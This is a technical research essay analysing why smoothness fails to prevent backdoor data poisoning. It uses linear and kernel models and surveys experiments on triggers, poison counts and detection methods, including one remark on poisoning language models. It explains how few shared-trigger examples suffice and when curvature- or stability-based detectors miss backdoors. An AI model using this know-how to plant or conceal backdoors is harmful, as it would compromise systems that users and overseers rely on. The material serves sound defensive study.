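Let *u* and *v* be perpendicular vectors of length 1. Suppose that *u* · *x* = 0 for every clean photograph *x*, so clean photographs don't vary along *u*. Suppose also that *v* · *x* is −1 for clean trucks and +1 for clean deer, and that the photographs vary in other ways unrelated to class. If trucks are labelled −1 and deer +1, the linear function of least norm that fits the clean data is *f*(*x*) = *v* · *x*.

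An attacker now adds trucks shifted by 4*u* and labels them "deer". The least-norm linear fit becomes

*f*(*x*) = *v* · *x* + 0.5 *u* · *x*.

A clean truck still gets −1, because *u* · *x* is zero, and clean accuracy is unchanged. A truck with the trigger gets −1 + 0.5 × 4 = +1, so the backdoor works on any truck, whether or not it was in the training set.

| Measure | Clean fit | Backdoored fit |
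|---|---|---|
| Norm, with *k*(*x*, *x*′) = *x* · *x*′ | 1 | 1.12 |
| Lipschitz constant | 1 | 1.12 |
| Highest degree of the waves | 1 | 1 |
| Curvature of the clean loss along *u* | 0 | 0 |

For a linear function, the norm and the Lipschitz constant both equal the length of the weight vector. The backdoor raises this length from 1 to √(1² + 0.5²), an increase of 12%. The function contains only waves of degree 1, the lowest degree above a constant. The norm also rises by 12% for the two-layer ReLU NTK, because its function space includes the linear functions and its kernel treats all directions alike, which makes a linear function's norm proportional to the length of its weight vector.

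Flatness does no better at separating the two fits. Changing the weight along *u* does not affect any output on clean data, so the clean loss is perfectly flat in that direction. Searching for flat minima of the clean loss therefore does not favour a slope of 0 along *u* over a slope of 0.5.

Manoj and Blum proved a general version of this example. If the clean data occupy only some of the dimensions available to a linear classifier, a trigger at right angles to those dimensions gives a successful backdoor once the training set contains enough clean and poisoned examples. If the data occupy a small enough fraction of the available dimensions, a random direction also works, because most of it lies outside the dimensions the data occupy.

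They also found a case in which smoothness does protect the owner. Let γ be the largest margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest example) that any linear classifier achieves on the clean data. If the weight vector may be no longer than 1/γ and the trigger is no longer than γ, then with enough data no permitted classifier can fit all the labels with the required confidence. In the example γ is 1, so the weight vector's length is limited to 1. The clean fit uses all of that, leaving nothing for a slope along *u*. But a limit of 1.12 would allow the backdoor with the trigger of length 4, so the owner would have to set the limit almost exactly, without knowing the margin of the clean data.

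### Many small changes add up

A trigger of length 4 may look small to a person even though it is twice the distance between the two classes along *v*, because people don't judge images by this kind of length. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at 1,024 pixels. If *u* is spread evenly over all of them, with some entries positive and others negative, each entry has size 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trigger 4*u* then changes each number by about 0.072, or about 18 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

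The weight on each number is 0.5 × 0.018, or 0.009. Each change therefore moves the output by 0.072 × 0.009, or about 0.00065. All 3,072 changes push the same way and together move the output by 2, which is enough to change the classification from a clear truck to a clear deer. If only the 27 numbers in a three-by-three patch changed by the same amount, the output would move by less than 0.02.

But a patch that moves all 27 numbers from 0 to 1 has length √27, or 5.2, so it is larger than the faint pattern across the whole photograph. It also needs a smaller slope, 2/5.2, or 0.38. How small a trigger looks is therefore a poor guide to whether a Lipschitz constant can exclude it.

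This adding up of small changes first attracted attention in work on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone alters to make a trained model err, without touching its training data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*. Changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by ε*mn*, which grows with *n* even though each input changes by only ε. They also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

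Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the ordinary output *w* · *x* also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio between the two stays constant. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and retrained the classifier. The changes needed to fool it looked just as strong as before, although the images had about 50 times as many pixels. The objection is right about dimension, but it does not apply to an unused direction. Clean photographs contribute nothing along *u* however many pixels they have, so the trigger supplies the only signal there.

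Their own explanation of adversarial examples fits the backdoor better. A boundary between classes can tilt along a direction in which the data hardly vary, which brings it closer to the data without changing how it classifies them. In the linear example, the backdoor tilts the boundary by about 27 degrees and reduces its distance to a clean truck from 1 to 0.89. *Cassandra* (2020) detects backdoored networks using a similar effect. Clean inputs need smaller perturbations to cross the boundary in a backdoored network than in a clean one. The paper attributes this to a more complicated boundary, but the same effect occurs in the linear example, where the boundary is straight.

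### Unused directions in real data and real networks

Real photographs vary in almost every direction, but only very slightly in most of them. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) measured this in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. For CIFAR-10, 98 directions out of 3,072 account for 90% of the variance, and 216 account for 95%. For MNIST, the figures are 86 and 153 out of 784.

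They then asked what a network does in directions that the data leave out entirely. They studied a two-layer ReLU network with a trained first layer and a fixed second one. Each update to a neuron's incoming weights is a combination of training inputs, so training never changes the part of those weights at right angles to the data. That part keeps its random starting value. With high probability, the gradient along the unused directions has a length of at least

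√(*k*ℓ / 2*md*),

where *k* of the *m* neurons are active at the input and ℓ of the *d* dimensions are unused. If CIFAR-10 images lay exactly in 216 dimensions and half the neurons were active, the bound would be 0.48.

So clean training does not make a network flat in directions where it has no data. The leftover slope is random rather than chosen by an attacker, but Melamed and colleagues proved that, under further conditions, a small change along these directions can flip the predicted class. A smaller random start or a penalty on the size of the weights reduces the leftover slope. The smaller start would not remove a backdoor like the one in the linear example, because the least-norm fit there has no leftover slope and the poisoned labels alone create the slope along *u*.

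The linear example shows that a smooth model can contain a backdoor, but it does not represent well how a deep network's output changes from one answer to the other. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes an exact method for tracing a network's output along a straight line between two inputs. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and in the paper's experiments the line from an image to an adversarial version of it crossed many linear pieces, more than lines in random directions did. The gradient at a clean image therefore may not predict what a trigger will do.

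### The surface around triggered inputs

Grosse and colleagues used trained networks to test the older hypothesis that triggered images are surrounded by their original class. If so, adding a little noise to a triggered image would often return it to its original class, and predictions would be less consistent around triggered images than around clean ones.

Their measure, *W*_σ, starts from the class probabilities under noise,

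*p*_c(*x*) = Pr[ the network assigns *x* + σ*z* to class *c* ],

where *z* is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 for each pixel value. They estimated these probabilities by drawing the noise repeatedly, and *W*_σ expresses how uncertain the resulting prediction is. It is low if nearly all the noisy copies receive the same class. This is closest to the Lipschitz sense of smoothness, but it is local, and it concerns the predicted class instead of the numerical output.

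The networks included residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The triggers were small patterns of different sizes, one of them a smiley face. Grosse and colleagues compared inputs carrying the training trigger with clean inputs and with inputs carrying a pattern the network had never seen. Predictions were far more stable around the triggered inputs than around the other two kinds, especially when the noise was weak. They call this *backdoor smoothing* and attribute it to other features of the image becoming irrelevant once the trigger is present.

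More successful backdoors showed the effect more strongly. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the backdoor's success rate and the average *W*_σ was −0.77 over 17 cases. On Fashion-MNIST, where the attacker targeted each of the ten classes in turn with either a small trigger or the larger smiley, it was −0.58 over 79 combinations of network and target class. Both figures exclude backdoors that did no better than random guessing, which on Fashion-MNIST were 19 of 50 combinations for the small trigger and 2 of 50 for the smiley. The Fashion-MNIST correlation pools an easy trigger with a hard one, so it may partly reflect a difference between the two patterns.

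Grosse and colleagues also tested whether *W*_σ could be used to distinguish batches of triggered inputs from batches of clean ones. On 3 clean and 9 backdoored networks, they used a statistical test that compares how widely *W*_σ varies in two batches. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST.

Patterns that were never planted can also have this effect. The Neural Cleanse method searches a finished network for the smallest change that sends every image to one chosen class. Grosse and colleagues ran it on clean and backdoored networks and added the resulting patterns to clean images. Their test flagged every pattern as a backdoor, although none had appeared in training. Results were mixed for universal adversarial perturbations, which cause errors on many images but need not send them all to the same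 class. On CIFAR-10 the area was 0.05, meaning that the test separated the two groups but the clean images were the more uniform group. On Fashion-MNIST it was 0.56, close to guessing.

A stable region around an input therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. The crafted patterns are also a problem for premise 2, because they can stably override the content of an image even in a network trained on clean data.

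The results are good evidence against the idea that a backdoor is a narrow spike. If the attacker's class fills the neighbourhood of a triggered image, averaging the predictions over that neighbourhood returns the attacker's class. But *W*_σ doesn't measure how steeply the output changes between the clean image and the triggered one, and a function can be flat around both images but steep between them.

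Random noise also tests any particular direction only weakly. In the linear example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.072 per number has a typical length of 4, the same as the trigger, but it moves the output by about 0.08, while the trigger moves it by 2. The clean truck would look very stable under *W*_σ even though the trigger flips its class. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this in practice when they added random noise to training images as a defence. Error rates on adversarial examples were still 86% and 90%, compared with 89% for a similar network trained without the noise.

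### Later tests with other disturbances

Later researchers have mostly looked for backdoor smoothing to detect triggered inputs, using disturbances other than Gaussian noise. In *SCALE-UP*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) multiplied an image's pixel values by a growing factor and capped them at the maximum brightness. In backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, confidence in the original prediction fell for clean images but stayed fairly stable for triggered ones. In a clean network it fell for both, so the stability came from the backdoor, not the trigger pattern itself. The stability appeared both for a patch and for ISSBA, an attack that gives every image its own faint trigger.

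Guo and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the result, using kernel regression with a Gaussian-shaped kernel. The theorem covers the limit in which poisoned examples become as numerous as clean ones, and their experiment also used many poisoned examples to reach a success rate of at least 99%. Neither is much evidence about a weak backdoor planted with a handful of examples.

*Mellivora Capensis* (2024) reports a tougher test, using adversarial perturbations instead of random ones. Most poisoned examples kept their predicted class, both for a patch trigger and for a trigger blended into the whole image. *MDTD* (2023) estimates the smallest change to an input that changes a network's prediction, and flags inputs for which this distance is unusually short or long compared with clean ones, so it does not depend on triggered inputs always being more stable.

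Some triggers don't produce this effect. STRIP, an older detection method, lays clean images over a suspicious one and checks whether the prediction stays the same. In Guo and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, its area under the ROC curve was 0.99 for a patch trigger but 0.48 for WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly, and 0.50 for ISSBA. *MISA* (2021) found that, for several types of trigger, predictions under STRIP were about equally uncertain for clean and triggered images, and that triggers in the main part of the image could make predictions more uncertain.

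These failures don't necessarily mean that the surface around the triggered image is rough. In one *MISA* case, the overlaid image had white pixels where the trigger was, which cancelled the trigger, so there was no reason to expect the prediction to stay the same. Noise that is weak compared with the trigger avoids this problem, which may be why Grosse and colleagues saw the clearest differences at small σ.

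A more basic limit depends on what the attacker wants the trigger to do. In the experiments above, the trigger usually sends every image to one class. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) also studied backdoors that move each image to the next class in the list, and backdoors whose poisoned examples have random labels. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a patch or a warp as the trigger. With a single target class, the attack success rate approached 100% within the first ten passes through the data. With the other two kinds of label, it stayed below clean accuracy during those passes, and with random labels it was close to zero.

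They conclude that detection methods based on stable predictions assume the link between trigger and label is simpler to learn than the ordinary features, and that this assumption often fails for these attacks. This agrees with Grosse and colleagues' explanation of backdoor smoothing. To label a truck as the class after "truck", a network has to detect the trigger and recognise the truck, so its prediction still depends on the rest of the image.

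## Whether a smooth fit keeps a few poisoned examples

Premise 3, that clean examples outweigh the few poisoned ones near them, can hold only if a ridge penalty or early stopping lets the model leave some training labels unfitted. Even then, the number of clean examples often matters less than how different the trigger makes an input from clean ones, as measured by the kernel, and how many poisoned examples share the trigger.

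### One truck and one patched truck

Consider kernel regression with two training examples, a clean truck labelled −1 and a patched truck labelled +1, for "deer". Each has similarity 1 to itself and similarity *r* to the other. The labels (−1, +1) form an eigenvector of *K* with eigenvalue 1 − *r*, so a ridge of strength *c* (σ in the earlier formulas) shrinks them by a known fraction, and the output at the patched truck is

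*f*(patched truck) = (1 − *r*) / (1 − *r* + *c*).

With *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.01, this is 0.91, so the fit keeps nearly all of the poisoned label. With *r* = 0.99 and *c* = 0.1, it is 0.09, so the fit keeps almost none of it.

For the Gaussian-shaped kernel with length scale ℓ, a small trigger of size *s* gives 1 − *r* ≈ *s*²/2ℓ². The fit keeps half of the poisoned label when *s* = ℓ√(2*c*), more when the trigger is larger and less when it is smaller. A similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a trigger of size about 0.46ℓ, and 0.99 to one of about 0.14ℓ. Smoothness therefore erases only triggers that are small relative to both the length scale and the ridge.

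With a single clean truck, though, the output at the patched truck never drops below zero. The ridge shrinks both labels equally, so in the second case the clean truck's own output is only −0.09. To overrule the poisoned label rather than just weaken it, the clean side needs more examples. Suppose the training set contains a very large number of trucks practically identical to the clean one, and *c* stays the same. The fit at the clean trucks is then almost exactly −1, and the output at the patched truck approaches

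(1 − *r*² − *cr*) / (1 − *r*² + *c*).

| Similarity *r* | Ridge *c* | Output at the patched truck, one clean truck | Output at the patched truck, very many clean trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.909 | 0.905 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.345 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.334 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.091 | −0.660 |

Premise 3 is true in the last row, where the patched truck gets the label "truck" even though its training label is "deer". This happens when *c* exceeds (1 − *r*²)/*r*, which for a small trigger means that *s* is below about ℓ√*c*. In the first row, even an unlimited number of clean trucks makes almost no difference. Without a ridge, both formulas give exactly 1 for any *r* below 1.

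### Examples that share a trigger

An attacker normally puts the same trigger on every poisoned example, and this changes the arithmetic. Return to the unused direction from the linear example. Let one coordinate of the input equal *a* in every patched truck and 0 in every clean photograph. Assume that the rest of the model outputs −1 for any truck, patched or not, and hold that part fixed. The only thing left to choose is the weight *w* on the trigger coordinate. With *m* patched trucks labelled +1, ridge regression minimises

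*m*(−1 + *wa* − 1)² + *cw*².

Setting the derivative to zero gives *w* = 2*ma*/(*ma*² + *c*), so the output for a truck with the trigger is

−1 + 2*ma*² / (*ma*² + *c*).

It changes sign when *ma*² exceeds *c*. With *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 5, that takes more than 20 patched trucks. The formula does not include the number of clean trucks, because a clean truck's trigger coordinate is zero and its error therefore does not depend on *w*.

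Random label errors behave differently. Suppose *m* truck images are mislabelled "deer", and each differs from the other trucks by an amount *a* along a coordinate that no other example uses. The model can fit each mistake only through that example's own coordinate, so each is a separate problem with *m* = 1.

| Trucks labelled "deer" | Output, shared trigger | Output, separate peculiarities |
|---|---|---|
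| 1 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 10 | −0.33 | −0.90 |
| 21 | 0.02 | −0.90 |
| 100 | 0.67 | −0.90 |

A hundred random errors have no effect on each other, while a hundred patched trucks all push the same weight in the same direction. Fitting the shared trigger exactly takes a weight of 2/*a* = 4, which adds 16 to the squared norm however many patched trucks there are. Fitting 100 separate errors exactly adds 1,600. A preference for functions of small norm therefore discourages memorising random mistakes, but a backdoor adds little to the norm. Intuitions about averaging come mostly from random noise, and they don't carry over to backdoors.

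Experiments support at least the direction of these effects. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) studied how model complexity, the poison fraction and the trigger affect the way classifiers learn a backdoor. It reports that a larger or more visible trigger makes the backdoor more effective, as a rule based on *ma*² would predict.

### When the clean data vary along the trigger

In real clean photographs, the trigger coordinate is rarely exactly zero. Suppose that it varies with variance *v* and that this variation is unrelated to class. A weight *w* on the trigger coordinate then adds an error of about *nvw*² over *n* training examples. This has the same form as the ridge penalty, so the condition for the backdoor becomes

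*ma*² > *c* + *nv*.

Here clean data do dilute the poison. With no ridge, the condition is that the poison fraction *m*/*n* times *a*²/*v* exceeds 1, so it depends only on the share of poisoned examples and the size of the trigger relative to the natural variation.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve a fuller version of this problem. Their clean data form two Gaussian clouds, one per class, and the attacker shifts a fraction π of one class along a trigger direction and relabels it. For a linear classifier trained by least squares, with a trigger direction unrelated to the class difference, the attack success rate depends on *e* = π*A*², where *A* is the trigger size in standard deviations of the data. When poison is rare, the success rate is

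Φ( −*S* + (1 + 2*S*²)/*S* · *e*/(*e* + 2) ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function and *S* measures how well separated the classes are, so that clean accuracy is Φ(*S*). Half of the triggered inputs receive the attacker's label when *e* = 2*S*²/(1 + *S*²). For well-separated classes this is close to 2. Since π counts only one of two equal classes, the poison fraction of the whole training set is π/2, and the condition becomes the one above.

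With *S* = 2, clean accuracy is 97.7%. If the attacker poisons 1% of the source class, the trigger must be about 12.6 standard deviations long to succeed half the time. Photographs barely vary in many directions, so a trigger of this length along one of them can still be a small change. With a hundredth as many poisoned examples, the trigger must be ten times as long. The success rate cannot exceed 99.4% for *S* = 2. These results are for a model with fixed features. Seddik and Seddik find that when poison is rare, a weaker trigger is enough for a model that learns its features.

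*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) gives a related formula for high-dimensional ridge regression. It assumes Gaussian inputs with random labels, so the clean model's output centres on zero. For poison fraction *p* and trigger size *a*, a direct calculation gives an average triggered output of *a*²*p*/(1 + *a*²*p*) as the ridge goes to zero. This has the same saturating shape as *ma*²/(*ma*² + *c*). The published formula is twice as large, which looks like a mistake because it would take the output towards 2 when the poisoned label is 1.

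They also found that, for values resembling MNIST and a poison fraction near 1%, strengthening the ridge tended to make the attack more successful, and they report the same tendency in experiments on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that they measure success as the probability that the triggered output exceeds zero. A ridge lowers the average output but also reduces its random scatter, and their theoretical model has no clean signal for the trigger to overcome. A ridge can still erase a backdoor, as the truck example shows.

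### Why clean performance hardly changes

In the Gaussian model, the success rate initially rises in proportion to π, while clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π². Seddik and Seddik explain that, to first order, the poison shifts the clean margins of the two classes by opposite amounts, so the effects on accuracy cancel.

A small amount of poison has little effect on clean loss for a more general reason. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies how much poison without a trigger damages performance on clean data. If the training loss depends smoothly enough on the poison rate ε, and the clean solution is a minimum with upward curvature in every direction, the parameters move in proportion to ε. The clean loss has zero slope at its minimum, so this movement raises it only in proportion to ε². The output on triggered inputs need not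 be at a minimum, so it can change in proportion to ε. At a poison rate of 1%, the change in triggered output scales with 0.01 and the rise in clean loss with 0.0001.

This result may not hold for large language models. When Halder and colleagues trained language models on partly corrupted text, the damage to clean predictions scaled as a non-integer power of ε. Some assumption of the smooth theory must therefore fail in these models, and the researchers suggest heavy-tailed data and limited training time as possible reasons.

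### Numbers and shares

Whether the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the data depends partly on how the ridge scales with the size of the training set. If the training objective sums the errors and *c* is fixed, the threshold stays at the example's 20 patched trucks however much clean data there is. If the objective averages the errors and adds λ‖*f*‖², multiplying it by *n*, the number of training examples, gives *c* = *n*λ. With 5,000 training examples and λ = 0.001, *c* is again 5. With 50,000 examples, *c* is 50 and the threshold rises to 200 patched trucks, which is still 0.4% of the data.

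Training that stops early can behave like the first case. Suppose the model sees each example once and updates its weights after each with step size η, using half the squared error as its loss. A clean truck has a zero in the trigger coordinate, so it never changes *w*. Each patched truck multiplies the remaining gap between the triggered output and +1 by 1 − η*a*². Starting from −1, the triggered output after *m* patched trucks is

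1 − 2(1 − η*a*²)^*m*.

If η*a*² = 0.01, it becomes positive after 69 patched trucks, whether the model has trained on ten thousand clean examples or ten billion. More clean data makes the training run longer, but the extra steps don't change the weight that carries the backdoor.

This may help explain why Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents for language models of very different sizes, although those models are not linear and are not trained with squared loss. The toy model also leaves out weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and clean data that vary along the trigger direction. Both would work against the attacker by pushing *w* back towards zero.

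### Many copies of one poisoned example

The linear calculation assumes a trigger coordinate that clean data don't use. A kernel with a limited length scale allows another simplifying assumption, that all the poisoned examples are close enough together to be nearly identical under the kernel. Granziol derives the effect of such a cluster.

Let *m* poisoned examples lie at practically the same point ζ, all with the label *y*. Write *k* for the similarity of ζ to itself and *c* = *n*λ for the ridge. Ignore the clean examples for the moment. By symmetry all the poisoned examples get the same weight α, and each of the *m* equations reads

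*km*α + *n*λα = *y*.

So α = *y*/(*n*λ + *km*), and the weights of the whole cluster add up to *my*/(*n*λ + *km*). At a triggered test input *x*₀, whose similarity to the cluster is *k*₀, the cluster therefore contributes

*k*₀*y* · *m* / (*n*λ + *km*).

For small *m* the effect grows in proportion to *m*. It reaches half its maximum at *m* = *n*λ/*k*, and each further copy adds less. If λ is zero, *m* cancels and one poisoned example has the same effect, *k*₀*y*/*k*, as any number of copies.

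Hayase and Oh give an exact formula for adding one poisoned example without a ridge, which keeps the clean data in the calculation. Let *x*ₚ be the poisoned example and *f* the prediction of the clean model. Adding the example changes the prediction at an input *x* by

(*y* − *f*(*x*ₚ)) · *k̃*(*x*, *x*ₚ) / *k̃*(*x*ₚ, *x*ₚ),

where *k̃* is the similarity that remains after removing everything the clean examples can account for. At *x*ₚ itself the ratio is 1, so the prediction there becomes exactly *y*. No number of clean examples can prevent this unless their features reproduce those of *x*ₚ completely. At other triggered inputs the ratio may be much smaller, which is a question about transfer to inputs the model has not seen.

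Hayase and Oh also use this formula to show that, without a ridge, a smaller trigger during training can have a larger effect. In the shared-trigger example, the weight is 2/*a* when *c* = 0, so halving the training trigger doubles the weight needed to fit the poisoned label, and a full-sized trigger at test time then moves the output twice as far. A ridge removes this effect for very small triggers, because *w* is close to 2*ma*/*c* when *a* is small, so the weight shrinks with the trigger and the fit misses the label.

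Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can, with high probability, plant a backdoor in a linear model with a norm penalty, if the example is large enough relative to the penalty. The shared-trigger formula is consistent with this result, since with *m* = 1 the condition is *a*² > *c*. However, such an example may be an obvious outlier, and Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave open whether a filter would catch it.

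### What happens if clean examples are close by

Granziol's derivation assumes that clean examples have a negligible effect at the trigger. In the two-truck example, with one poisoned example and *k* = 1, his formula gives an output of 1/(1 + *c*) at the poisoned example. For *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.01, that is 0.99, close to the exact value of 0.91. For *r* = 0.99 and *c* = 0.1, the formula gives 0.91, but the exact output is 0.09 with one clean truck nearby and −0.66 with very many, so the assumption makes the backdoor look strong where the clean data would erase it.

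The same correction that Hayase and Oh use also works with a ridge. Let *f*₀ be the clean model's output at ζ. With a poisoned label of +1, the exact output there after adding *m* copies is

*f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) · *mk̃* / (*c* + *mk̃*),

where *k̃* is now 1 − *r*²/(1 + *c*) if there is one clean truck, and 1 − *r*² if there are very many. For *r* = 0.99 and very many clean trucks, *k̃* is only 0.02. The clean examples already account for 98% of the poisoned example's similarity to itself, and each copy has to act through the remaining 2%.

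The dependence on *m* still saturates after the correction. At *r* = 0.99 and *c* = 0.1, the output at the patched truck is negative for up to four poisoned copies and turns positive at the fifth however many clean trucks there are. So premise 3 can hold against one poisoned example and fail against five. If *c* grows with the size of the training set, so does this threshold.

When *r* is small, *k̃* is close to 1 and Granziol's assumption is harmless. The shared-trigger result fits the same pattern, with *k̃* = *a*² and *f*₀ = −1. In both cases the clean data counteract the backdoor to the extent that their features overlap with those of the poisoned examples, so a large number of clean examples is not enough by itself.

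### The near-clone regime

Some defences look for directions in which the loss is unusually sensitive to the input, on the theory that a backdoor must create one. Granziol uses his formula to identify conditions under which the backdoor stays strong but this sensitivity fades.

Take the Gaussian-shaped kernel and let δ be the distance from the triggered test input to the poisoned cluster. (Granziol calls this distance *r*.) The cluster's contribution to the output is a rounded hill centred on ζ, with height *m*/(*n*λ + *m*) times *y*. At distance δ from the top, the contribution is e^(−δ²/2ℓ²) times that height, and its squared slope is

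(δ²/ℓ⁴) × (contribution)².

He calls the case where δ is much smaller than ℓ the *near-clone regime*, because the kernel treats the test input as almost a copy of the poisoned ones. With ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the contribution is only 0.5% below its maximum, but its squared slope is 1% of the squared contribution. At δ = 0.01, that share falls to 0.01%. The slope is small because the test input lies close to where the contribution peaks. A linear model has no such regime, since its slope is the same everywhere.

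The squared slope sets the size of the Gauss–Newton term, one part of the loss's curvature. This term lies along a single direction and can reveal the trigger as a spike. For squared loss, the curvature also has a second part, equal to the remaining error times the curvature of the function itself, which need not vanish at the top of the hill. When *m* = *n*λ, for example, it is 1/(4ℓ²) there, measured against the poisoned label. But it is the same in every direction at that point, so it does not single out the trigger.

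Outside the near-clone regime, a weak backdoor can be hard to detect. Granziol points out that the backdoor's contribution at first grows in proportion to *m*, while the Gauss–Newton term grows with the square of the contribution. A contribution of 0.1 therefore adds a hundredth of the curvature that a contribution of 1 would add at the same place, which may be too little to distinguish from the curvature that clean training produces.

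The function still has a slope between a clean truck and a patched one. The hill is steepest one length scale ℓ from its peak, where its slope is about 0.61 times its height divided by ℓ, and a measurement there could detect that steepness. Granziol's result is closer to what Grosse and colleagues found in their experiments, where the function changes little around the triggered input itself.

It is harder to say when real data satisfy these conditions. Granziol's formula requires clean trucks to be much more than one length scale from the poisoned cluster, and the near-clone regime requires new patched trucks to be much less than one length scale from it. Every new patched truck is a clean truck plus the patch, so the patch has to be a large change under the kernel while the differences between trucks are small. In pixels, two photographs of different trucks usually differ far more than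 one photograph does with and without a small patch, so a kernel that compares raw pixels with a single length scale is a poor candidate. Granziol relies instead on measurements of the features inside trained networks, which may bring patched images together. His proposed defence, a penalty on input gradients, increases the effective length scale so that more triggers become small relative to it.

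### Fitted label noise and narrow spikes

Belkin describes kernel machines that fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well, a case of *benign overfitting*. His simplex example might seem to support a weaker form of premise 3, since the wrong label in it affects only a small region.

Ordinary smooth kernels don't reliably behave this way. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) studied regression with random label noise and a fixed number of input dimensions. They considered functions that fit the training labels more closely than the noise level allows and whose norm is at most a constant multiple of the least-norm fit's. They proved that, for many standard kernels, the error of such a function stays above some fixed level however much data it receives. The result extends to the NTKs of ReLU networks of any depth.

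In the proof, a smooth function that passes near a wrong label cannot return to the correct value immediately, so it is also wrong in a region around that point. As the number of training examples *n* grows, the volume of each region shrinks like 1/*n*, but the number of wrong labels grows like *n*, so the total error doesn't go away. The theorem does not show that image classifiers are affected equally, because the size of the remaining error may depend on the dimension, and Haas and colleagues note that benign overfitting is more common in classification than in regression.

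To contain the errors, they add a narrow spike to the kernel:

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = *k*_smooth(*x*, *x*′) + ρ *k*_spike(*x*, *x*′).

If the spike is narrow enough, it gives a similarity of 1 between a training point and itself and practically 0 between different points. The table of similarities becomes *K*_smooth + ρ*I*, which is the matrix used in ridge regression with *c* = ρ. Away from the training points, the spikes contribute nothing, so the model predicts like a ridge regression that does not fit many of the noisy labels. At each training point, a spike adds the difference between the label and the smooth part's prediction. Haas and colleagues proved that, with suitable choices of ρ and the spike's width, the predictions of such a model approach the best possible ones as the training data grow, even though it fits every label.

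They got the same effect in neural networks by adding a small, fast oscillation to the ReLU activation. In one experiment, they trained two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden neurons on 15 noisy points around a circle. The ordinary network fitted too smooth a curve through the noisy points and predicted poorly between them. The modified network fitted the noise with sharp spikes and came close to the best possible error. When they removed the oscillation after training, the spikes disappeared and the underlying signal remained.

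Narrow spikes are harmless on average, but an adversary can choose inputs that land on them. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) describes cases where memorising label errors leaves test accuracy high but makes a classifier much easier to fool with adversarial examples. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that fitting uniformly random label errors guarantees this vulnerability once the training set is large enough, although in its experiments human labelling mistakes did less harm than uniform noise at the same rate. For linear models, *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proves that the least-norm fit is always vulnerable when its overfitting is benign, even if the true function is robust. Under suitable conditions, no ridge penalty makes both ordinary and adversarial error small.

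A backdoor has another advantage over these memorised errors because it does not need the spikes. In a model with a spiky kernel, a single mislabelled truck affects the smooth part very little, and its spike covers only inputs almost identical to it. Patched trucks also get spikes, but the smooth part fits them as ridge regression would. Once *ma*² exceeds ρ, the smooth part gives the attacker's label to trucks that carry the trigger, even far from every spike.

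## Whether the trigger works on inputs never seen in training

For a backdoor to work, the network has to fit the poisoned examples, and the trigger also has to work on new photographs. Premise 4 is that it won't, because a network continues the pattern of its clean data on unfamiliar inputs. This is nearly true of a network trained without poison, which labelled only 5.5% of striped trucks and 6.2% of patched trucks "deer" in Hayase and Oh's experiments. The premise fails if a few poisoned examples can change the network's answer on trucks that look quite different from the poisoned ones.

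### How far one poisoned example reaches

Hayase and Oh's formula for one added example answers this exactly for kernel regression without a ridge. The change in the prediction at an input *x* is the error that the poisoned example *x*ₚ corrects, multiplied by the example's reach at *x*,

*A*(*x*) = *k̃*(*x*, *x*ₚ) / *k̃*(*x*ₚ, *x*ₚ).

As before, *k̃* is the overlap between two inputs' features that remains after removing what the clean examples account for. Written out, it is

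*k̃*(*x*, *x*′) = *k*(*x*, *x*′) − *k*(*x*, *X*) *K*⁻¹ *k*(*X*, *x*′),

where *X* contains only the clean examples.

Suppose the clean model gives −1 for every truck, patched or not, and the poisoned label is +1. The error is then 2, and a new patched truck gets −1 + 2*A*, where *A* is the reach. The backdoor works on that truck if *A* exceeds ½. In the earlier linear example with an unused direction, the only leftover feature is the trigger coordinate, so the reach is the size of the test trigger divided by the size of the training trigger. If the two triggers are the same size, the reach is 1 for every truck, and a single poisoned example plants a backdoor that works on all of them.

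Most kernels are not this uniform. Hayase and Oh approximate the reach by treating each triggered image as a small change to a clean training image. The features of the clean images then drop out, leaving only what the trigger adds to them. The reach is large if the trigger changes the new truck's features in much the same way as it changed the poisoned truck's. The approximation ignores that a truck not seen in training also has some features that the training data don't determine.

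The same approximation underlies the earlier result that a fainter training trigger can have a larger effect when there is no ridge. That result assumes that features change smoothly with the input. The features of a ReLU network's NTK change more abruptly, so the effect levels off for very faint triggers instead of continuing to grow.

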